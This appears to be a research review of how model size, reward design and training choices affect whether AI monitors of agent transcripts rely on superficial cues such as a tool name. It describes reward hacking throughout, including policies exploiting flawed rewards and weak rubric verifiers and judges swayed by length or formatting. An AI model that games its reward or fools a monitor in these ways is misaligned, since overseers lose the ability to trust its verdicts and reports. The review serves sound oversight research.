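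The researchers trained one 8B judge on each pair in a single random order and another on each pair in both orders. A third also saw both orders but earned a reward only if it chose correctly both times. The researchers call this a consistency reward. The table gives results on a test of about 12,700 pairs.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% |
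| 8B, one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| 8B, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| 8B, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| 70B, both orders | 61.2% | 21.9% |

Training on both orders hardly changed how often the verdict depended on order. This is unsurprising because random ordering had already made position useless for predicting the label. On a smaller test of 350 pairs, training on both orders did reduce the share of verdicts that changed with order from 32.9% to 27.7%. The untrained model already had the bias, and it persisted after the correlation between position and label was removed from the data.

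On the large test, the consistency reward lowered the rate of changed verdicts by 8 points, but average accuracy in a single order fell from 58.8% to 58.3%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the benefit.

The 70B judge changed its verdict 15 percentage points less often than the 8B judge trained on the same data. Adding the consistency reward to the 8B judge closed just over half of that gap. Whitehouse and colleagues report no 70B judge of this kind with the consistency reward, so its effect at the larger size is unknown. The two judges also started from different releases of Llama (3.1 and 3.3). Some of the changed verdicts may reflect uncertainty rather than a preference for one position, since an uncertain judge can change its verdict after any edit to its input.

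Removing the cue from the input worked even better at the smaller size. An 8B judge that scored each answer separately, and so could not see their order, ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave both answers the same score in 9.4%. A developer can similarly replace tool names in a monitor's input with neutral labels, as long as the names are never evidence.

*J1* also trained an 8B judge with a penalty for wrong verdicts in addition to the reward for right ones. Under the usual GRPO normalisation, the penalty should have had no effect, but this judge's scores on six tests differed from the original judge's by 0.1 to 6.3 points. Much of that difference is probably variation between runs, so a gap of a few points between two single runs is weak evidence of the reward's effect.

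### How an evidence-based reward can fail

The two-part reward works only if a monitor can't guess the type of misconduct from the cue. In the opening calculation, using the cue earns more reward on positives once it lets the monitor guess the type correctly more than 61% of the time. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, 40% is enough. A monitor can easily reach these rates if `sync_bridge` appears mainly in one type of misconduct, or if one type makes up most of the positives.

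The customer-records example is an extreme case because all the misconduct is of one type. A monitor that always writes "data leak" gets the type right whenever its verdict is right, so the rewards go back to 0.95 for using the cue and 0.85 for using the evidence. Asking the monitor to identify the harmful step may not help either, since that step is often the `sync_bridge` call. The reward would have to depend on something the monitor can't infer from the tool name, such as who received the records and which rule that broke.

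Free-form explanations are harder to guess, but scoring them usually requires a judge model, which has its own biases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for up to 12 biases. They counted how many correct judgments became wrong after they added an irrelevant feature, such as extra length or an invented citation. The judges' overall rates ranged from 10% to 42%. Qwen3-8B reversed 41% of its correct judgments in the length test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate but still reversed 22% when the worse answer had more attractive formatting. A monitor trained against such a judge could learn to write long, well-formatted explanations instead of accurate ones.

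A judge's accuracy does not predict this weakness well. Two of the reward models got about 83% of the unaltered pairs right, but one reversed 23.3% of its correct judgments and the other 11.4%. Letting the judge investigate for itself doesn't remove the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied judges that use tools to inspect an agent's work, and its categories of error include stopping the search too early, inventing evidence and trusting an authority over their own findings.

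Better data can make a judge more robust without a more elaborate reward. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by SFT and GRPO, with a reward for the right choice and a penalty for bad formatting. The model's rate of reversed judgments fell from 26.9% to 20.7% with ordinary data, and to 10.8% when the data included wrong answers with appealing features. The training covered the same kinds of bias as the test, so the judge may still be vulnerable to other kinds.

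Judging is also easier when the judge can compare the explanation with a known answer. Li and colleagues gave their judge a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it. When a different judge model marked the final test, the share of correct pairs barely changed, from 21.1% to 20.9%, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from exploiting one judge's quirks, though two judges can share a bias. For a monitor, the equivalent reference would be a short record of the harmful action and why it was wrong, which the data generator can save when it creates the transcript.

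### Scoring simple policies before training

Before training, the developer can write a few fixed rules for answering and run their answers through the actual reward code. The rules should at least include always flagging, never flagging and following only the cue. None of these rules uses the evidence, so none should earn as much reward as a monitor that does.

The table does this for the opening example, with equal numbers of positives and negatives and four equally common types of misconduct. It also includes a weak monitor that flags 60% of positives and 30% of negatives, and correctly names the type of misconduct for 12% of the positives it flags. The last column uses a reward of 1 only if both verdicts in a matched pair are right. It assumes that errors within a pair are independent and that both transcripts contain the same cue.

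| Policy | Verdict only | Half verdict, half type | Type only | Both verdicts in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Never flag | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cue only | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Evidence, 85% accurate | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Weak monitor | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The verdict-only reward fails the check because following the cue earns the most reward. The type-only reward looks safe for a monitor that already reads the evidence well, but a weak monitor would earn more by never flagging anything. That incentive could have led Qwen3-4B to call nearly all code safe. The half-and-half reward narrowly passes.

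The pair reward is zero for the three simple policies, because each gives the same verdict to both transcripts in a pair. But success can be rare at first. The untrained Qwen3-4B got only 7.5% of code pairs right. At that rate, more than half of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them. A developer might need to do more SFT first.

The developer should compute the scores using the class proportions of the real training data. If only 10% of the transcripts are positives, a policy that never flags earns 0.90 under a verdict-only reward, more than the evidence reader's 0.85. The developer should also test more than one cue-only policy. The word-count classifier from the data audit is a good candidate because it can combine many weak cues that nobody has listed.

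If a judge model scores explanations, the fixed policies need explanations too. One test gives every flagged transcript the same vague explanation, such as "the agent sent data to an unauthorised recipient". Another keeps the correct verdict but attaches an explanation from a different transcript. If the judge accepts many of these explanations, a monitor can earn the reward without finding the evidence.

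Finally, the developer needs to estimate how much reward the small and large models would each get by reading the evidence. The developer can do this by giving both models a short period of SFT, then testing them on transcripts where the cue is equally common in both classes. If the small model's estimated reward is below the cue-only score and the large model's is above it, the reward favors relying on the cue for the small model but not for the large one. A difference in their cue effects after training would then depend on the reward as well as on size.

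## What experiments that changed only model size have found

Several experiments have changed only the size of the model, keeping the training data and objective fixed. Larger models relied more on a cue in some experiments and less in others, and in a few, size made no difference. Much of this variation comes from differences in how the training objective treats rare examples, whether the models had any pretraining, and whether the evidence is hard to use or unreliable.

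The most direct experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers or very small networks. Their numerical results don't carry over to language models, but the explanations they tested could also apply to monitors.

### Larger classifiers that memorised the exceptions

The clearest case of size making a shortcut worse comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers of many sizes on two datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the cue is gender. In Waterbirds, the label is whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is a cue because most of the waterbirds appear against water.

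For CelebA, the researchers varied the width of a neural network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they varied the number of features computed from a fixed, pretrained network's output, from 1 to 10,000. The training objective gave extra weight to rare groups, such as blond men, so that each combination of label and cue counted equally overall.

Average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest model and more than 60% for large models that fitted the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while no model that fitted all the training data had one below 42.4%.

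Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, and tested that explanation on artificial data. Their 3,000 training examples had an easily read cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and noisy evidence. At the noise levels they chose, the best rule using only the evidence would be right about 84% of the time. To fit the training set perfectly, a model that follows the cue has to memorise 300 exceptions, while one that follows the evidence has to memorise about 480. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, a large model will follow the cue. A small model can't memorise the exceptions to the cue, but they carry extra weight in training, so it has to use the evidence to get them right.

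Two changes to the artificial data support this account. Larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones when the researchers replaced the cue with noise, and also when the cue agreed with the label only half the time, so that a model relying on it would have had to memorise 1,500 exceptions. The researchers also proved a version of the result for linear models. If at most one training example in 2,001 is an exception, and the cue is much less noisy than the evidence, a large enough model gets at least two-thirds of some group wrong, while a small one can get less than a quarter of every group wrong.

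The same counting works for the customer-records example. Relying on the tool name `sync_bridge` leaves 200 exceptions to memorise among the 2,000 transcripts. If a monitor can judge 85% of the transcripts correctly from the evidence, relying on the evidence leaves 300, so the tool name requires less memorising. At 95%, the evidence leaves only 100 and requires less memorising than the tool name. A larger monitor may be better at both memorising and reading the evidence, and the memorisation account alone doesn't determine which improvement matters more.

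The size of monitors also makes the result difficult to apply to them. In these experiments, worst-group error rose as models became large enough to fit the training data. In the artificial data, it then levelled off at around 55%. A monitor with 4 billion parameters can probably already memorise 200 exceptions, so comparing it with one of 70 billion may miss the size range in which the error rose.

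### Changing the objective and the starting model

Changing the classifiers' training method reversed the effect of model size. The table shows Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA results for three ways of handling the rare groups.

| Training | Worst-group error | As models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Rare groups get extra weight | 25.6% for the smallest model, over 60% for large ones | Gets worse |
| Every example counts equally | Over 50% at every size | Stays poor |
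| Common groups cut down to the size of the rarest | 15.1% for a large model | Improves |

Removing examples from the common groups discarded more than 96% of the training data, yet the large model's average error was 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the best small model trained with extra weights. Both methods balance the groups, but they affect a large model differently. Once a model fits every training example, its loss on each is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by a weight changes little. In the linear version of the problem, a large model reaches the same solution with or without weights. Removing common examples does change the solution, because it leaves fewer examples that a model relying on the evidence would have to memorise.

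Most developers don't know which cue to balance, so they train on average loss, with every example counting equally. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) studied this case more broadly, using Waterbirds, two tasks from CelebA, and MultiNLI, a language dataset in which the model decides how one sentence relates to another. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" and "nobody" in the second sentence are a cue for contradiction. The researchers varied the depth and width of several types of network and trained each network until it fitted almost all the training data, using the same training settings within each series of sizes.

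In these experiments, greater size did not raise worst-group error. Whether it lowered the error depended on the dataset and on pretraining:

| Starting point | Waterbirds | CelebA (both tasks) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Larger is better | Little change | Larger is better |
| Random weights | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Pham, Chan and colleagues report that going from a pretrained network with 18 layers to one with 152 lowered worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%, but they do not specify whether that is a relative reduction or a number of percentage points. The same increase in depth made no clear difference when the networks started from random weights, so the extra layers alone were not enough to reduce the shortcut. A plausible reason is that a larger network learns more useful features during pretraining, such as the shapes of birds, and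 can then use that evidence more easily.

This is probably a better guide to monitors than the CelebA result with extra weights, because developers nearly always start from a pretrained language model. But it also complicates the meaning of "size", because a large pretrained model differs from a small one in what it has already learned as well as in what it can compute. Such an experiment measures the combined effect of both differences, even if every model in the family had the same pretraining data.

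The training objective could still matter more than size. The pretrained networks' gains on Waterbirds started from a very poor level. Pham, Chan and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for their average-loss training, compared with 84.6% in earlier work that trained on whichever group had the highest loss. On MultiNLI the figures were 67.5% and 77.7%. The figures come from different experiments, so the gaps are only approximate. Training on the highest-loss group also requires labels for the cue.

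Training on average loss may do little to discourage shortcuts, whatever the model's size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a cue and test error for regression models. Using the cue can improve performance when the test data resemble the training data.

### When the task is too hard for a small model

*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) provides the most direct support for blaming shortcuts on small size. Sreekumar and Boddeti varied both task difficulty and model size, and found that small networks relied more on a cue than large ones when the evidence was hard to use. When the evidence was unreliable, large networks relied on the cue more.

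The networks classified points on a plane. Each point had a label and a cue, both with two possible values. In most of the training data, the cue always matched the label. In the rest, the researchers set the cue at random, so it matched the label half the time. If 10% of the examples have random cues, the cue matches the label in 95% of the whole set.

The experiments measured the shortcut by comparing accuracy on test points where the cue always matched the correct answer with accuracy on points where the cue was random. A network that used only the cue would get 100% right on the first kind and 50% on the second, while one that used only the evidence would do equally well on both. The experiments covered networks of different depths and widths on three kinds of task.

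In the easy task, the points formed well-separated clusters that a straight line could divide by label, and the networks hardly used the cue. Under ordinary training, a shortcut began to appear only when about 99% of the examples were the kind where the cue always matched. When the researchers put the two kinds of example in separate training batches, having 1% of examples with a random cue was enough to prevent the shortcut.

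The hard task used points arranged like the blades of a windmill. The label determined which blades a point could lie on, and the cue determined whether it was near the centre or far from it. A network could get the cue from a point's distance from the centre. To predict the label from the evidence, it had to learn where the edges of the blades were, which the researchers could make harder by bending the blades. A rule based on the evidence could always predict the label perfectly.

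At any given difficulty, larger networks relied less on the cue. Bending the blades more made a network of fixed size rely more on the cue. Adding examples with a random cue reduced this reliance at every size, but larger networks still did better with the same number of added examples. Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that models learn shortcuts when a task is disproportionately difficult for their capacity.

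In the third task, the clusters overlapped, so no rule based on the evidence could be right every time. Larger networks relied more on the cue in this task, especially when few training examples had a random cue. Memorisation would explain this, since a large network can fit the exceptions one by one while using the cue for everything else.

The overlapping clusters resemble the artificial data in the 2020 experiments, where the evidence was right only about 84% of the time. Sagawa and colleagues noted that they assumed noisy evidence and left accurate but complicated evidence to future work. The windmill task has evidence of that second kind, and the effect of size reversed there. The two projects' results therefore agree where their conditions match.

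The three tasks have rough equivalents in monitoring:

| Task | Customer-records example | Effect of a larger network in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The tool call marks the recipient as unauthorised | Little shortcut to reduce |
| Hard | The monitor must connect an early instruction with an address forty steps later | Relies less on the cue |
| Impossible to get fully right | The transcript doesn't show who was authorised, or some labels are wrong | Relies more on the cue |

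A developer whose small monitor relies on `sync_bridge` would need to know which row applies. If people with the full transcript agree on the label and can point to the evidence, one of the first two rows probably applies. A larger model may then help if the evidence is hard to connect. If people can't agree, a larger model could make the shortcut worse, and the developer should first correct the labels or add the missing information. A real dataset is likely to contain all three kinds of transcript, so the overall effect of size would depend on the proportion of each.

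The experiment is limited as evidence about monitors because the networks were tiny, had no pretraining and read two numbers per example instead of a long transcript. The workshop paper also shows the size comparisons only in plots, without exact values, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its magnitude.

### How easily a model can extract the cue

Difficulty depends on the cue as well as on the evidence. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A tool name is highly available because it is the same string every time and may appear in many steps. Whether a recipient had permission is much less available, even if it predicts the label perfectly.

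The researchers generated 100-dimensional inputs containing two features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The other was less predictive, but the researchers could make its signal many times stronger. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and measured how much more each network relied on the less predictive feature than a statistically optimal classifier would. This comparison matters because some reliance on a cue is rational when the evidence is noisy.

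The networks relied more on the less predictive of two features when its signal was strong enough. In one setting, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the other feature 85%, but the other feature's signal was 64 times as strong. The researchers kept these data fixed and varied the network's depth and width. Deeper networks showed a larger bias towards the stronger signal.

Linear models were almost unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function introduced a bias. The researchers also derived this contrast mathematically for a simplified case. It fits Verma's finding that DistilBERT's performance fell more than a linear classifier's on unfamiliar news subjects, although those two models also differed in pretraining.

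Larger language models usually have more layers, so the result on depth suggests they might rely more on an obvious cue. However, the networks started from random weights and even the better feature was wrong one time in ten, both of which favour the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues also tested image networks, including one with pretraining, and found that pretraining helped and could change how available a feature was. A pretrained monitor may already be good at recognising who received a file, which would make that evidence more available before monitor training begins.

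Enlarging the bird in each photograph, or removing parts of the background, made the network rely more on the bird, even though the network's size and how well the cue predicted the label stayed the same. The equivalent for a monitor would be to change how many times `sync_bridge` appears in a transcript. Two experiments with a cue strength of 90% could get different results because the name appears once per transcript in one and twenty times in the other.

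Availability also affects the order of learning. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed simplified networks in which the remaining error on a feature shrinks as

e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λ measures how readily the network learns the feature. Suppose λ is ten times as large for the cue as for the evidence. When the error on the cue has fallen to 10% of its starting value, the error on the evidence is still at about 79%. A monitor tested at that point would look heavily dependent on the cue, even if more training would teach it to use the evidence.

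In the same analysis, the features behind shortcuts still had a larger influence on the output after training had finished, so more training doesn't always solve the problem. Lim and colleagues saw similar patterns in an 18-layer image network but did not compare sizes. But if small and large monitors learn at different speeds, testing both after the same number of steps could show a difference that would shrink or grow with further training.

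### Language models with planted cues

In more recent experiments, researchers have planted cues in the training data of language models. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They built nine training sets covering mathematics, questions about documents and instruction-following, and put a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the examples in each set.

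The researchers trained models with SFT, DPO and KTO. DPO and KTO train a model from answers marked as better or worse, without the sampling and rewards of GRPO. The researchers evaluated 162 models, one for each combination of three sizes, nine datasets, three methods and two levels of the pattern. They did not repeat any runs, so the results don't show how much they would vary by chance.

Many of the patterns did too little harm to show whether model size mattered. In one document task, some examples had an irrelevant date in only the preferred answer. Raising the share of these examples from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points across all sizes and methods, and some models became slightly more accurate.

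The largest drops in accuracy came from a document task in which the preferred answer in the affected examples was always "no answer". The table shows the change in percentage points when the share of these examples rose from 10% to 90%.

| Training method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −32.0 | −34.9 | −40.2 |
| KTO | −6.3 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| DPO | +0.2 | −6.3 | −1.5 |

With SFT, the largest model lost the most accuracy. With KTO and DPO, the 8B model lost the most, and the 70B model lost little. Testing only SFT might have led researchers to conclude that size made the problem worse, while comparing only the 8B and 70B models under KTO would have led them to the opposite conclusion. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

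SFT also used three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO and KTO used one pass at learning rates four to seven times lower, so some of the difference between the rows may come from the amount of training. The 3B model is from Llama 3.2, a later release than Llama 3.1, which includes the other two models, so only the comparison of 8B and 70B stays within one release.

This table also does not measure a cue effect. A model that learns to reply "no answer" has copied a narrow set of training answers, and the researchers did not test whether adding or removing a feature of the input changed its reply. Such a model only loosely resembles a monitor that follows a tool name.

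Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, had closer control over both size and cue strength. They trained models with 100 million to one billion parameters from random weights on invented biographies. The surname was a cue for each person's six attributes, such as university and employer. It determined an attribute with a probability the researchers chose, and otherwise they picked the attribute at random from all possible values.

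The training data covered 10,000 people, each described in 50 ways. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about known people and to reply "I don't know" about unknown ones. In the test, a model could recall the individual or guess from the surname. The known and unknown groups had similar names, so the names did not indicate which reply was appropriate.

As the surname became a stronger cue, the models recalled fewer facts about known people and more often guessed about unknown ones. Making the models up to ten times larger did not reduce these problems. This is good evidence that, within the range tested, adding parameters alone was not enough to overcome the cue. But the models had to recall facts from training, whereas a monitor is given the evidence in its input. The largest model was also smaller than most language models that developers train as monitors.

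The errors were hard to spot from the models' confidence. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested several detectors of wrong answers, including some that read internal activations, and all became much less accurate as the surname became more predictive. So a developer can't assume that a monitor will show low confidence when it is relying on a cue.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a larger model may also be better at finding flaws in the reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies (the models that choose actions) in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these settings and compared each with the true objective. The largest policy had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting.

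Performance on the true objective fell under five of the nine rewards, and in four of those five it dropped abruptly at a certain level of capability. In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten journeys, but the policies were rewarded for high average speed. Small policies learned to merge a car onto the motorway with little disruption, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the reward by speeding up motorway traffic, but the stopped car never arrived and the average journey took longer.

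Increasing model size did not always do harm. In the video game, policies were rewarded for surviving without shooting, while the true objective was the score. Larger policies survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both the reward and the score rose. A larger model does harm only if the reward has a flaw that a smaller model is less able to find or exploit.

That condition makes the traffic result a poor guide to simple cues. Flagging every transcript with `sync_bridge` requires almost no skill, so a small monitor can do it as well as a large one. The result is more relevant to exploits that require skill, such as writing a false explanation that convinces a judge model. Model size could therefore have a different effect when the reward scores explanations than when it depends only on the verdict.

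*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison, using language models and GRPO. The policies answered medical and scientific questions. A verifier model checked each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier considered met. A separate panel of three stronger models checked the same answers but did not affect training.

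Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked which criteria a policy had started to earn credit for. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, for which all three panel members rejected the credit. It measures how much of the newly earned reward came from fooling the verifier. The researchers first trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a weak verifier and with a strong one, then repeated the medical experiment with the weak verifier at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

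| Policy size | Verifier | Exploitation rate at first check | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39% | 65% |
| 14B | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | about 39% | about 64% |
| 32B | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | about 39% | about 64% |
| 7B | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21% throughout | 15–21% throughout |

More than quadrupling the size of the policy barely changed the exploitation rate, while replacing the verifier lowered that rate by more than 40 points at the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that in their setting the exploitation was not an artifact of using small models. The larger policies earned more credit from the panel, so their answers were better overall, but they exploited the verifier at a similar rate. A single quality score would have shown only the improvement.

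Size mattered less here than in the traffic simulation, perhaps because the exploits required little skill. The weak verifier often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a criterion, or that were on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. A 7B model can write such answers easily. A monitor whose explanations are graded by a weak judge could have the same problem at any of these sizes.

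The comparison is well controlled. All three policies came from one model family and were trained with the same questions, verifier and settings, although the larger two trained for slightly fewer steps (450 and 400, against 475 for the 7B model). However, the comparison covers only one subject and one run per size. The researchers also did not train the 14B or 32B policies with the strong verifier, so it is unknown whether a better verifier would help larger models as much.

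These policies write answers, and those in the earlier simulations control cars or insulin doses. None reads a transcript and decides whether to flag it. No published experiment appears to have trained monitors of several sizes by reinforcement learning while controlling cue strength, though one may exist. *J1* comes close with its 8B and 70B judges but does not vary cue strength.

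## Choosing and training models that differ only in size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need a small and a large model that are otherwise alike. The usual choice is two models from one family. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning across languages, estimates the effect of size this way because models in a family share an architecture, a pretraining mixture and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). But the developer may still have trained them differently after pretraining.

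### What differs within the Qwen3 family

Small monitors often start from a Qwen3 model. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and two mixture-of-experts models. All eight had about 36 trillion tokens of pretraining, so the problem in isolating the effect of size is post-training rather than the amount of pretraining data.

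| Model | Post-training | Layers | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Distilled | 28 | 32,000 |
| 1.7B | Distilled | 28 | 32,000 |
| 4B | Distilled | 36 | 128,000 |
| 8B | Distilled | 36 | 128,000 |
| 14B | Distilled | 40 | 128,000 |
| 32B | Four stages | 64 | 128,000 |
| 30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | Distilled | 48 | 128,000 |
| 235B-A22B (mixture of experts) | Four stages | 94 | 128,000 |

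Only the 32B and 235B models went through all four training stages, which alternate between SFT and reinforcement learning. The other six were trained by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They first trained on answers written by teacher models. They then generated their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities towards those of the 32B or 235B model.

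The choice between these routes matters even at a fixed size. Qwen Team finished training a partly distilled 8B model in two ways. The model scored 67.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition after reinforcement learning and 74.4% after further distillation, which took a tenth of the computing time. Comparing the 8B model with the 32B one therefore mixes the effect of size with that of the training route. Distillation could also hide an effect of size, because a small model trained to imitate the 32B model may learn to rely on any cue the larger model uses.

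The models also differ in how well they handle long inputs. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the 32B model led the 4B model by 3.3 points at 4,000 tokens and by 19.6 points at 128,000. This difference may be a real effect of size. A pipeline that cuts the start of a long transcript to fit the 1.7B model's limit would add a difference that isn't due to size, because that monitor would not get the instruction about who may receive the records.

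Two pairs in the table come fairly close to differing only in size. The 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same depth, input limit and post-training route, and so do the 4B and 8B models. But the larger model in each pair is only two or three times the size of the smaller.

To compare a wider range of sizes, the experimenter can start from base models, the versions saved before post-training, and post-train them all in the same way. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares architectures without any post-training for a similar reason, since the post-training data or objective could otherwise cause a difference. Base models of different sizes still differ in depth, and Qwen Team set the pretraining learning rate and batch size separately for each model.

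Tülu 3 is an alternative for those who want models that already follow instructions. Its 8B and 70B versions share one post-training recipe, and a checkpoint is available from every stage, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). Both monitors can start from the same stage and differ about ninefold in size.

### Cleaner contrasts and their costs

| Option | What stays the same | What still differs | Cost |
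|---|---|---|---|
| Base models from one family | Usually the pretraining data | Depth, pretraining settings | Post-training at every size |
| Suites built for research | Data and its order | Depth, learning rate | Little, but the models are weak |
| New models of different widths | Whatever the experimenter fixes | Best learning rate | Thousands of GPU hours |
| A model and its pruned version | The original pretraining | Retraining after pruning | Pruning and retraining |
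| Adapters of different rank | The base model and its size | How far training can change it | One training run per rank |

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first widely used suite of this kind. It has eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints released for each. The models still differ in more than width. The learning rate is eight times higher for the smallest than for the largest, and the 1B model has 16 layers while the 410M model has 24. Going by their names, the largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest, but the ratio is about 600 without the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back.

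Pythia is now mostly useful for studying mechanisms. Its models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of Qwen3's total. The training sequences were 2,048 tokens long, which is too short for most agent transcripts.

Newer suites add other controls. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) crosses two sizes (1B and 8B) with two amounts of pretraining data and two versions of that data, one containing planted passages repeated up to 256 times. It studies memorisation, but its design is close to what a study of cues needs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses an extension of Pythia with ten random seeds for each of five sizes up to 410M, which lets researchers check whether a gap between sizes exceeds the variation between runs. *DataDecide* (2025) varies the pretraining data across 14 scales. *A Systematic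 Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) trains five sizes on one Chinese corpus because earlier studies had mixed model families.

Training new models gives the most control, but the experimenter must decide what "equal pretraining" means. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models with one and four billion parameters from random weights, then gave them the same mathematics text, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows their final accuracy on mathematics problems.

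| What was equal in general pretraining | 1B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (320 and 80 billion tokens) | 20.1% | 15.7% |
| Tokens (80 billion each) | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Tokens (160 billion each) | 17.5% | 27.8% |

The larger model is worse in the first two rows and much better in the third. An experimenter who tested only one condition could have reported that greater size hurts performance or that it helps, depending on the condition.

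Training takes approximately six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by a common estimate. On a chip that manages 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, training the pair in the last row would take about 3,300 hours. Training an 8B model with as much pretraining as Qwen3 would take about 1.2 million hours. Few researchers have that much compute, so the models most of them train from scratch will be much weaker than real monitors.

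Pruning removes layers or other parts from a trained model, so the small model inherits the large one's pretraining. Pruning usually damages the model, and developers repair it with more training, often distillation from the original. The large model needs the same extra training, or the two will differ in training as well as size.

### Why adapter rank is not model size

Varying adapter rank is cheap and can look like a way to vary capacity. LoRA, the standard method, freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it:

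new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

Here r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000. A low rank limits how training can change the model, but a 70B model with a rank-1 adapter still computes with all 70 billion of its original parameters.

Rank doesn't even control the size of the change very well. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) found that the changes LoRA learns have a far lower effective rank than the rank setting allows. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that very low ranks perform about as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

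High ranks can also fail for reasons unrelated to capacity. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that performance under GRPO collapsed abruptly at high rank, whereas an earlier study with larger batches and tuned settings had found no collapse. The paper attributes the disagreement to a combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule, training length and other settings.

Some evidence suggests that limiting the change to a model affects shortcuts. *Belief-Sim* (2026) trained models to predict how susceptible people were to misinformation, then removed a shortcut feature from the input. On one dataset, a fully fine-tuned Qwen model changed 11% of its predictions, while one with only its final layer trained changed none. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) removed the weaker components of the weight changes after fine-tuning, which reduced the gap caused by a shortcut by up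 to five times. Training with LoRA at the same rank did not explain the improvement, so limiting rank in advance is not equivalent to removing those components afterwards. Neither experiment measures the effect of model size.

A more ordinary mistake is to fully fine-tune the small monitor but use LoRA for the large one to save memory. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which studies classifiers of unsafe prompts, cites earlier work in which LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower than full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. That comparison used 10 to 20 seeds and a separate set for choosing models. If the large model needs LoRA, the small one should use it too.

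### Matching the training

The experimenter can give every model the same examples or the same computation. Processing a transcript takes about eight times as much computation with a 32B model as with a 4B one, so under equal computation the 4B monitor could sample 64 verdicts per transcript instead of eight. On transcripts that it judges correctly 5% of the time, this would raise the share of verdict groups that produce any learning from 34% to 96%.

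To isolate the effect of size, the main comparison should give each model the same number of examples, passes and sampled answers. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) matches two model sizes on the number of words seen and treats the results as a comparison under one fixed recipe. Equal computation is the right basis for deciding how to spend a fixed budget.

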